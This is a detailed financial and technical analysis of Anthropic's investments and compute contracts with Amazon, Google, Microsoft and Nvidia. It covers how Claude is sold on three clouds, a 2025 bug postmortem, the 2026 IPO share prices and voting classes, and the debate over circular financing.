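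The contract is important to Amazon but does not dominate its cloud business. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, calculates that $11 billion a year is about 6 percent of AWS's current annual sales. Sean estimates that the contract is a larger share, about 19 percent, of AWS's backlog, the future spending customers have promised.

### Why neither withdrew

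Amazon and Google had more to gain by continuing to back Anthropic, even though the arrival of Microsoft and Nvidia had disadvantages for them. Businesses could now buy Claude from a third large cloud, and Nvidia's engineers would help it run better on chips that compete with Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs.

If Amazon and Alphabet had left in November 2025, they would have sold large blocks of unlisted stock three months before investors in the February 2026 Series G round paid almost twice the September price. The new investors' money also helped Anthropic pay for compute, including compute from Amazon and Google.

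The Azure deal didn't take much business away from Amazon and Alphabet, because Anthropic needed more capacity than any one supplier could provide. The November agreement with Microsoft covered up to one gigawatt. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic signed agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that works with Google on TPUs. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Amazon and Google are each more than twice its Azure minimum, and the two companies would have left those sales to competitors if they had walked away.

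Amazon also could hardly expect Anthropic to be exclusive when it was investing in OpenAI itself. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to invest another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. OpenAI expanded its own AWS commitment by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon may therefore end up investing more in OpenAI than in Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models and had already accepted Amazon as a fellow investor in Anthropic and a fellow supplier to it.

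### What "primary cloud provider and training partner" still gives Amazon

Anthropic used the word "primary" for Amazon in November 2025 and again in the Series H announcement the following May, but did not define it either time. The word can't refer to the minimum spending, because Google's minimum is larger both in total and per year.

The term "training partner" has more substance. The Next Web reports that the April agreement commits Anthropic to Amazon's Trainium chips through a future generation called Trainium4, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would use the five gigawatts to train and run its models. A large training run keeps many thousands of chips working together for weeks, which exposes faults in the chips, their connections and the software. Amazon can fix these before other customers encounter them. Anthropic's engineers also write code specifically for Trainium and would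 have to rewrite it to move the work elsewhere.

The arrangement helps Amazon sell its chips to others, since few companies will risk an expensive training run on chips that no leading developer has used. OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. Amazon's investment in OpenAI was probably a major reason, but Anthropic's experience with Trainium must have made the decision easier. In return, Amazon has contractual obligations to Anthropic on the performance of its chips.

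Amazon can also keep more of what Anthropic pays than Microsoft can, provided Trainium does the work about as well as Nvidia's GPUs. When Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs from Azure, Microsoft has to buy them from Nvidia, which keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit. Amazon designs Trainium itself and pays only to have it made.

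## How Claude is sold and run on three clouds

Customers can buy Claude through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry, but Anthropic does not necessarily train or run the model on the cloud where they buy it. For more than six months after Microsoft began selling Claude through Foundry, the model did not run on Azure.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Kahn puts the cost of answering customers' requests at $2.4 billion, or 27 percent of that total. He also gives $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries. A cloud's sales of Claude are therefore a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic buys from it.

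Claude came to Azure through the commercial agreement of November 2025. In September 2025, customers could reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), Bedrock and Vertex AI. Microsoft added it to Foundry in November. Anthropic already listed Foundry as a place to get Claude by February 2026, when part of Microsoft's pledged money arrived through the sale of shares.

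### One request on three clouds

Suppose an insurer that keeps its records with Amazon Web Services (AWS) wants Claude to summarize damage claims. The insurer's software sends each claim to Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon checks that the insurer has permission, runs Claude on its own machines, returns the summary and adds the charge to the insurer's AWS bill. Vertex AI works in much the same way for Google's cloud customers.

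Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI can both run Claude in the European Union, according to a customer's question on Microsoft's support site, *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026). Sondre quotes Anthropic's promise, in the documentation for its office-work assistant Cowork, that no conversation data goes to Anthropic if the customer uses Bedrock or Vertex AI. In April 2026 that promise did not cover Foundry.

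When the insurer sent its claim through Foundry, Microsoft originally provided the address for requests, checked the insurer's identity and sent the bill, but Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure. The preview version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* called this "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure". Anthropic owned almost no data centers and rented mainly from Amazon and Google, so a claim sent to Azure may well have been processed on a Microsoft competitor's machine.

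Microsoft's data terms covered identity, billing and usage records, while Anthropic's covered the claim and Claude's summary. Anthropic typically kept this text for about 7 to 30 days, according to guidance on Microsoft's support site, and longer if it flagged the text for review. Customers could arrange for Anthropic to keep none of it.

The insurer might still have preferred Foundry to buying directly from Anthropic, because spending on Claude counts toward a customer's Azure commitment. If it had promised to spend $10 million on Azure but found uses for only $9 million, it could have spent the last million on Claude at no extra cost.

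### What changed in Foundry in June 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft and Anthropic moved Foundry's Claude service out of preview and began running it on Azure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* quotes Nvidia as saying the models run on its GB300 GPUs, part of the Grace Blackwell family named in the November agreement. Customers can now keep processing within the United States. They pay in "Claude Consumption Units" on their Azure bill, but Anthropic remains the seller, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

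Anthropic still operates the model and processes the customer's data, but now on Azure's machines. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, any prompts and answers it retains stay on Azure. Billing records and the scores from its automated safety checks go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. Verdict reports that the original arrangement remains available for features and models that the Azure version lacks.

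This did not solve the German insurer's problem. In July InfoQ (2026) reported that customers could set up Claude at a Swedish address, but Azure might still process their requests in the United States. Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure and can keep their processing within the EU. Gregor Beuster, an engineer quoted by InfoQ, expected German companies to find OpenAI's models "much easier to get approved". An insurer that had to keep its data in Europe could therefore use Claude through Amazon or Google, or OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but not Claude through Microsoft.

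| | Bedrock | Vertex AI | Foundry at launch | Foundry on Azure, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machines run Claude | Amazon's | Google's | Anthropic's, mostly rented | Microsoft's |
| Who sends the bill | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Who processes the prompt | Amazon | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Processing only in the EU | Available | Available | Not available | Not available in July 2026 |

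### What the clouds keep and what Anthropic reports

Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their clouds in 2025. Reuters calculated this from about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales, as 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese financial news article. Microsoft's fee is not public.

The fee is worth paying if the clouds bring in enough new customers. Kahn's figures imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents to serve each dollar of sales in the first half of 2026. If that cost is the same for direct and cloud sales, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar sold directly and 69 cents of each dollar sold through a cloud, before paying for research and staff. It therefore loses 16 cents per dollar when a customer who would have bought directly uses a cloud, and gains 69 cents per dollar when a cloud brings in a customer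 it would otherwise have missed. Cloud sales raise Anthropic's earnings overall if at least a fifth of them come from such new customers. That seems likely, because many large businesses already have contracts with these providers. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it could not easily match the clouds' reach alone, 龙 reports.

Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud's fee as a marketing expense. If the insurer spends $100 through Bedrock, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of expense. If it used net reporting instead, it would report $84 of revenue and the same profit. Its 2025 revenue would have been about 8 percent lower on a net basis.

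OpenAI told investors and employees that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June 2026. That can't be true of 2025, when the fees were $351 million. It is plausible for the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic announced in May, since 16 percent of the cloud-sold part would be about $3.6 billion. Anthropic replied that accounting rules require gross reporting because it is the "principal" in these sales, the company that sets the price and is responsible for the service. Its case looks especially strong for Foundry, where it is the seller and operates the model. Comparing Anthropic with a company that reports net revenue still requires adjusting for the difference. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that most public software companies' figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

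Cloud sales have grown from a small part of Anthropic's business to almost half. The table combines annual revenue figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) with cloud shares reported by 龙 and EconoTimes.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
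| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) applies the 48 percent to January through September instead. EconoTimes' dates are more likely to be right, because the October prospectus gave detailed revenue only through June.

The published figures don't show how much each cloud sold. Microsoft can have contributed little in 2025, since Foundry began selling Claude only six weeks before the end of the year. The clouds' combined share then rose by just one percentage point in the first half of 2026, despite the addition of Azure. Foundry's sales may still have been small, they may have replaced sales on the other two clouds, or they may have been large while Anthropic's direct sales grew just as quickly.

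Anthropic depends on the clouds to pass on its customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60 percent of that. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even when it had a contract with the customer. The clouds can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how hard they promote Claude. But the sales come from many businesses, some of which could move to Anthropic's own API if a cloud treated Anthropic badly. No single customer accounted for more than 12 percent of revenue in 2025.

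### "Only" and "first"

In November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic called Claude the "only" frontier model on all three of the largest clouds. By the Series H announcement of May 28, it was calling Claude the "first".

OpenAI's models had reached Amazon's cloud in between. On April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft said they were revising an agreement that had required developers to use Azure for most OpenAI services. The next day Amazon began offering GPT-5.4 on Bedrock in preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 became generally available there in June, at the prices OpenAI charged directly. Amazon (2026) later added the GPT-5.6 family.

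That put OpenAI on two of the three clouds. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Amazon's mentioned Google Cloud, so "only" may still have been accurate in May. Anthropic did not explain the change to "first", but that word was safer for a company preparing to go public because it would stay true if OpenAI reached Google Cloud too.

Both claims also depend on what counts as a frontier model. All three clouds already carried Meta's Llama models, for example, which were less capable than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Available" meant only that customers could buy Claude through each cloud, since the Foundry version did not yet run on Azure when Anthropic made these claims.

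Claude's wide availability is becoming less of an advantage. According to The Next Web, all three cloud companies are converging on selling many developers' models and helping businesses build agents with them. A business that chose Claude partly because AWS didn't offer OpenAI's models can now use those models there too.

### Why Anthropic uses several kinds of chip

Using GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips gives Anthropic bargaining power and protects it against delays. It also gives Anthropic machines in many places, which lets it serve customers around the world.

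Anthropic can also save money by matching each job to a suitable chip. For example, a programmer waiting for an answer needs it quickly, while a batch of documents due the next morning can go to whatever machines are idle. The company has built software that assigns work to different chips and clouds. According to Forlini, Anthropic says this took years of investment and now lists AMD's GPUs among the chips the software can use.

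This flexibility has limits, because a request that arrives through Bedrock has to run on Amazon's machines and one sent to the Azure version of Foundry runs on Microsoft's. Anthropic has much more freedom with research, training and direct sales, which together account for most of its compute. But because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in minimum payments, the ability to switch helps it mainly when negotiating new contracts.

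Supporting several kinds of chip takes extra engineering. Anthropic has to write separate code for each kind and check that Claude performs equally well on all of them. A company that runs five models on four kinds of chip has 20 combinations to test after a change, compared with five on a single kind. The answers can't be identical word for word, because chips round numbers slightly differently and Claude normally chooses its words with some randomness. Anthropic therefore aims for equal quality, which is harder to test than an exact match.

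### Three bugs in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic explained them in unusual detail in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

The longest-lasting bug, which was unrelated to the type of chip, began on August 5, when Anthropic started sending about 0.8 percent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, engineers changed how they spread traffic among servers, which accidentally made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers.

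The other two bugs affected TPUs. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, and Claude began inserting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into some code. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

The remaining bug involved the way Claude picks its next word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and software then chooses among the most likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made that method leave out the most likely word. Claude could correctly give "Paris" a 95 percent probability as the capital of France, and the software could still drop it and choose a wrong answer such as "Lyon".

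The fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same question could get a bad answer one time and a good one the next. Engineers confirmed that the fault had affected the Haiku 3.5 model for nearly two weeks. They switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for finding the most likely words.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Users saw different symptoms at different rates depending on which machines handled their requests, so their complaints didn't point to one problem. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Some users suspected the company was deliberately weakening Claude to save compute. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and the technical detail in its account makes the denial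 believable.

The bugs had little effect on customers who bought Claude through the clouds. The two TPU bugs affected only Anthropic's own service, and the misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected almost none on Vertex AI. Anthropic fixed the routing on its own service on September 4, but the fix wasn't complete on Vertex AI until September 16 and on Bedrock until September 18, according to FAUN.dev.

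## What the shares are worth and what votes they carry

Investors in the February 2026 Series G paid $259.14 a share, according to Forge. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, so that price is equivalent to $25.91 a share today. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share in November, the Series G investors had slightly more than tripled their money in nine months.

### One billion dollars from February

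An investor who put $1 billion into the Series G received 3.86 million preferred shares. The split turned them into 38.6 million, and at the listing each converted into one ordinary share.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Series G | $25.91 | $1.00 billion |
| May 28 | Series H-1, the largest part of the Series H | $58.90 | $2.27 billion |
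| November 18 | Offering price | $83.00 | $3.20 billion |
| November 19 | First close on Nasdaq | $97.17 | $3.75 billion |
| November 23 to 27 | Low for the week | $73.85 | $2.85 billion |
| November 30 | Close | $106.45 | $4.11 billion |
| December 3 | Latest reported close | $119.68 | $4.62 billion |

The stock was volatile from the start. It opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The next week it fell below the offering price before recovering, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest price is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

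Forge's Series G price is weaker evidence than a company filing, but Amazon's accounts support it. Forge's price for the February round is 84 percent higher than the $140.97 a share it lists for the previous round, the Series F. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by 83 percent when the Series G set a new price.

Anthropic issued a small part of the Series G for less than $259.14 a share. Forge lists $501 million of stock at a 10 percent discount and $278 million at $20.93 a share before the split, a price that matches the conversion price of some of Amazon's old notes. These shares probably came from converted notes. Microsoft and Nvidia were investing new money, so they very likely paid the full $259.14, the price of about 97 percent of the round by value. Forge gives the same price for Series G-2, the stock that Google and Amazon agreed to buy in March and April.

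These prices also improve the estimate of what Microsoft paid in February. Its $3.2 billion gain in the June quarter came from the rise between the two rounds:

money paid = $3.2 billion ÷ ($589.01 ÷ $259.14 − 1) ≈ $2.5 billion

That is the top of the range calculated from company valuations, and half of Microsoft's maximum.

### Why valuations give the wrong answer

An investment of $1 billion in Anthropic's February round was worth $3.2 billion at the offering price. That is a smaller increase than the almost fourfold rise in the company's valuation, from $380 billion post-money in February to the $1.5 trillion that The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) gives for the listing.

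A valuation is the share price multiplied by a number of shares, and that number changes. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives the number of shares used to calculate it.

| | Valuation | Price per share | Number of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G | $380 billion | $25.91 | 14.7 billion |
| Series H | $965 billion | $58.90 | 16.4 billion |
| Listing, shares outstanding | $1.10 trillion | $83.00 | 13.2 billion |
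| Listing, with all shares Anthropic may still issue | $1.51 trillion | $83.00 | 18.1 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors took both share counts for the listing from the final prospectus. The larger count includes employees' options and unvested stock, and the shares that Amazon can still claim through its notes. The valuations in the private rounds must have included similar claims. Otherwise Anthropic could not have had 14.7 billion shares in February and only 13.2 billion after the listing, since it sold more than two billion new shares in between.

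The $1.10 trillion figure is therefore too small to compare with February's $380 billion. The $1.51 trillion figure is roughly comparable, but it covers 24 percent more shares, whose value doesn't belong to the February investors. A third figure, $1.03 trillion, leaves out 847 million shares that Anthropic gave to a charitable fund held by its own subsidiary, but the choice of figure doesn't affect the price of one share.

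### The $26 billion private placement

Anthropic (2026) reports that its public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and selling stockholders received the rest. At the same time and price, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of stock to seven companies in a private placement, bringing the total to $119.5 billion.

Early headlines gave smaller totals. The Irish Times' figure of $81 billion covers only the public offering, while *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) also includes the private placement. Both articles appeared before the underwriters, the banks running the offering, used their option to buy another 147 million shares for $12.2 billion.

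| Buyer | Role in Anthropic's computing | Paid | Shares received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud and TPUs | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| Nvidia | GPUs, mostly through cloud companies | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| AMD | GPUs | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million |
| Microsoft | Cloud | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
| Broadcom | Leased chips | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
| Micron | Memory chips | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
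| TSMC Partners | Chip manufacturing | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million |

Each buyer committed to a sum of money before it knew the share price, and had no say in setting that price. Nvidia's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares at $74, the middle of the range that Anthropic first proposed. The final price was higher, so Nvidia got about 15 million fewer shares. Anthropic paid the banks no fee on the shares it sold to these buyers, which saved it about $176 million compared with selling them in the public offering.

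The placement could go ahead only if the public offering did, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The offering could go ahead either way. Cape Fear Advisors add that the buyers did not sign a lock-up, which would have barred them from selling for a set period after the listing. But the shares are unregistered, and US securities law generally makes owners of such shares wait some months before selling them to the public.

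Nvidia's purchase and its November 2025 pledge were both $10 billion, but the purchase may not have been payment of the pledge. In the prospectus, Anthropic links two of the other purchases to earlier agreements: Google was using an option from 2026, and AMD was fulfilling part of its July commitment. Cape Fear Advisors link Nvidia's purchase to its pledge, but describe that link as their own. If Nvidia paid any of the pledge in the February round, it had less than $10 billion left to pay, so at least some of the November purchase was additional.

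Microsoft's $1 billion could be part of the roughly $2.5 billion it apparently still had to pay, or a separate investment. If it was a late payment, the delay was expensive, because the money bought 12 million shares at $83 each and would have bought 38.6 million in February.

### Who controls Anthropic

The shares in the placement are Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. Delaware law, for example, generally lets the owners of a class vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. Apart from votes, Class N is worth as much as the Class A stock that the public bought. If Nvidia sells its shares to an unaffiliated fund, they generally become Class A shares, and the fund can vote them.

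Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on the company's profits or assets.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
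| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. Stockholders elect the other directors in the general vote, but the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so all other voters together can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

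The trust's power has limits too. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left.

Microsoft and Nvidia hold Class N stock from the placement. Their February shares are probably Class N as well, because Anthropic created the class mainly for business partners, and Amazon and Google hold their much larger stakes in it. The lack of votes matters little to them. Even if every share in Anthropic carried a vote, a company with 1 percent of the stock would have only about half a percent of the general vote, and no vote in choosing the trust's directors. Nonvoting stock also has an advantage for large buyers, because US merger law requires advance notice of many big purchases of voting shares but not of nonvoting ones.

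### Why the exact holdings are hard to find

A prospectus must list every owner of more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors point out that this rule leaves Anthropic's biggest suppliers off the list, even Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the company, and Google, with 13.4 percent. Anthropic disclosed those two stakes elsewhere in the prospectus. The disclosed figures for Microsoft and Nvidia cover only what they bought in November 2025.

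Microsoft holds an estimated 108 million shares, or 0.8 percent of the company. A payment of $2.5 billion in February would have bought about 96 million of them, and the rest came from the placement. At the latest price the shares are worth about $13 billion, and Microsoft paid $3.5 billion for them. The stake is larger if Microsoft made another payment between the two purchases.

The range for Nvidia is much wider. If it paid almost nothing in February, it owns little more than its 120 million placement shares, or 0.9 percent of Anthropic, worth about $14 billion. If it paid its full $10 billion in February, it owns about 506 million shares, or 3.8 percent, worth about $61 billion. The larger stake would be too small for the list of large holders even if Nvidia's shares had votes.

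The companies' own filings help little because neither Microsoft nor Nvidia named Anthropic in anything it filed in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft did name Anthropic when announcing its June-quarter results, where it reported the $3.2 billion gain. Cape Fear Advisors appears to have counted only filed documents, and companies usually "furnish" results announcements to the regulator instead, which exposes them to less legal liability.

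US companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and they make that judgment themselves. The cloud company Akamai named Anthropic because the contract between them is worth about 39 percent of Akamai's annual revenue. Microsoft's contract with Anthropic is worth 2.1 percent of its annual revenue. Amazon names Anthropic at only 1.5 percent, so contract size doesn't explain every disclosure, but Amazon also has a very large investment in Anthropic.

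Nvidia's report for the quarter ending October 25 was due by December 4. The placement closed after that quarter ended, so Nvidia could decide whether the purchase was important enough to describe. In its November 17 results, Nvidia reported $20 billion of commitments to buy shares in other companies but didn't say whether this included the $10 billion for Anthropic.

### How the holdings appear in the accounts

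At the end of September, Microsoft was probably still valuing its Anthropic shares at the Series H price of $58.90, because no later round had set a new price. Class N shares don't trade, but a buyer on the open market would receive Class A shares, so both companies will probably now value their stakes at the Nasdaq price and update that value every quarter.

This will make their profits less predictable. If Anthropic's stock ends December at $119.68, Microsoft's estimated holding would add about $6.3 billion to its pre-tax profit for the quarter, almost twice the gain it reported in July. After that, every $10 change in the share price would raise or lower the quarter's profit by about $1.1 billion.

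Nvidia combines all its private stakes in one line of its balance sheet. That line rose from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion in the three months to April 26, the period in which the Series G closed (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia also committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February, so the increase doesn't show how much went to Anthropic. The listing may make the stake easier to estimate, because Nvidia will probably move its Anthropic shares to a separate line for stocks with a market price. If that line grows by much more than $14 billion in the quarter to January 2027, and no other holding explains the difference, Nvidia must have bought a substantial stake before the placement.

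## Whether the money moves in a circle

By late November 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had together invested at least $64 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to spend more than four times that sum with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

| Investor | Money invested | Minimum Anthropic must spend with it | Published conditions linking the two | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
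| Microsoft | About $3.5 billion (estimate) | $44.9 billion by June 2033, raised to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus | None | None on shares bought at the listing, probably none on the rest |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion at the listing, plus an unknown part of its 2025 pledge | Nothing directly, since cloud companies buy the chips | None | Same as Microsoft |
| Amazon | About $18 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion more, available as Amazon delivers capacity | None |
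| Alphabet | About $33 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion more, subject to revenue targets and terms of other compute deals | None |

Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Google all profit when Anthropic uses more compute and gain if its shares rise. None of the three cloud companies relies on Anthropic for much of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that an average year of the Google contract equals 4.1 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and the figures for Microsoft and Amazon are lower.

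Amazon's and Alphabet's contracts tie their investments to their sales, since the money they have yet to invest depends partly on how the compute deals go. Microsoft announced its investment and its Azure sale on the same day, but no published term makes one depend on the other. Nvidia's investment has the weakest link to its sales, because it sells its chips mostly to the companies that host Anthropic's computing rather than to Anthropic itself.

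### The charge of circular financing

Critics called the November 2025 deal circular almost at once. About a week later, Arpu, an online business publication, described such investments as "vendor financing disguised as venture capital". The German broadcaster DW and Global Finance's *The Circle Game* also give the deal as an example of circular dealmaking. *The Circle Game* writes that Microsoft and Nvidia "invested approximately $15 billion", but that was the maximum they had pledged.

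The argument has four steps:

1. Suppliers give a customer money.
2. The customer spends it on their products, which raises their sales.
3. Investors take those sales as proof of demand and pay more for shares in both the suppliers and the customer.
4. When new money stops coming in, sales and share prices fall together.

Circular deals can raise the investor's reported profit. Suppose a chip company pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends all of it on the company's chips. The chip company gets its $10 billion back and spends about $2.5 billion making the chips. Its accounts show $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, because buying shares doesn't count as an expense. But nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet, so the profit is real only if the shares are worth roughly what the chip company paid for them.

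Suppliers clearly did fund Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the total it had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had provided about $43 billion of this, and Nvidia between almost nothing and $10 billion, so the four had supplied roughly a third. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), the economist Dean Baker argues that they also helped indirectly, because investments by such large companies gave other investors the confidence to invest. That effect was surely important in 2023, when Anthropic had almost no revenue. The argument is less convincing for February 2026, when GIC and Coatue, which had no compute to sell, led a $30 billion round.

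Anthropic's purchases matter much more to some of its smaller suppliers than to the big cloud providers. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that a year of Anthropic's commitments equaled about 39 percent of Broadcom's annual revenue, 63 percent of SpaceX's and 23 times Nscale's.

Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, describes a loop in which Nvidia holds almost $21 billion of SpaceX stock, SpaceX borrows to buy Nvidia's chips, Anthropic rents the chips, and SpaceX reports the rent as AI revenue (Gibson, 2026, *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial*). Green asks how much of the demand for AI is "the same dollars doing laps". Each of these payments is real, but the loop leaves out the businesses that pay Anthropic for Claude. Green also compared a possible $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic with its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, although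 the company had taken in more than three times that amount in the first half of 2026.

The third step of the argument, about valuations, fits Amazon best, mainly because of its stake in Anthropic and not its sales. Baker calculates that about half of Amazon's income for the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of that stake. Amazon's shares cost about 21 times its reported yearly earnings, but almost 40 times its earnings from operations. For Alphabet, Baker puts the ratio at roughly 15, or 20 after removing gains that came largely from Anthropic and SpaceX. An investor who looks only at the lower ratios treats a one-time gain as if it would recur every year.

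In September, Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic will pay it over ten years under their contract. A fall in Anthropic's share price could therefore hurt Amazon's reported profits more than losing Anthropic as a customer would.

### The comparison with telecom loans

Around 2000, makers of telecom equipment lent heavily to their customers. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young American carrier. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, as did many similar companies, leaving Lucent with unpaid loans and far fewer customers. Lucent's revenue fell from $37.92 billion in 1999 to $11.80 billion in 2002, according to the investor Tunguz. Tunguz finds the similarities with Nvidia "striking" but thinks the differences matter.

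One difference is that Nvidia has mostly bought shares rather than made loans. Female Invest's *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* calls this "old-fashioned vendor financing" in a new form. If business turns bad, a lender can demand repayment on a fixed date and push the customer into bankruptcy, but a shareholder can't ask for its money back. Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments therefore don't add to what Anthropic owes.

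Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is much closer to the telecom loans. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years, and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Rijo reports that Anthropic can never draw the $42 billion as cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At 9 percent, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five.

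Anthropic could thus defer about a third of its Broadcom rent. Broadcom, like Lucent, would then be reporting business that its customer had promised to pay for later. Neither the Azure contract nor the reported terms of Nvidia's investment contains anything similar.

Besides buying shares in OpenAI, Nvidia has guaranteed financing for it. *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's online map of deals between AI companies, lists a $105 billion guarantee that Nvidia signed in August 2026. Press reports a month earlier had put the financing at $600 billion. A guarantor has to pay if the borrower can't, so Nvidia could lose far more on OpenAI in a downturn than on its Anthropic shares.

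### Who pays for Anthropic's compute today

Microsoft's money can cover only a small part of the $44.9 billion Azure contract, so Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere. Microsoft's maximum pledge of $5 billion is about a ninth of the contract, and the $3.5 billion it has probably invested so far, including its purchase at the listing, is about a thirteenth.

The same calculation gives higher figures for the older backers. Amazon's $18 billion equals 16 percent of Anthropic's minimum spending with it, and Alphabet's $33 billion equals 27 percent. If both companies paid everything still available, those shares would rise to 30 and 35 percent.

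These percentages understate how much the suppliers' money can help in the early years, because investors pay up front while Anthropic pays for compute over seven to ten years. Google invested about $30 billion in 2026, enough to cover almost two years of the average minimum payment to Google. Microsoft's $3.5 billion would cover about six months of Azure payments.

But Anthropic hasn't needed the investors' money to pay for computing. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of that, on computing and infrastructure, which left $7.1 billion for other costs.

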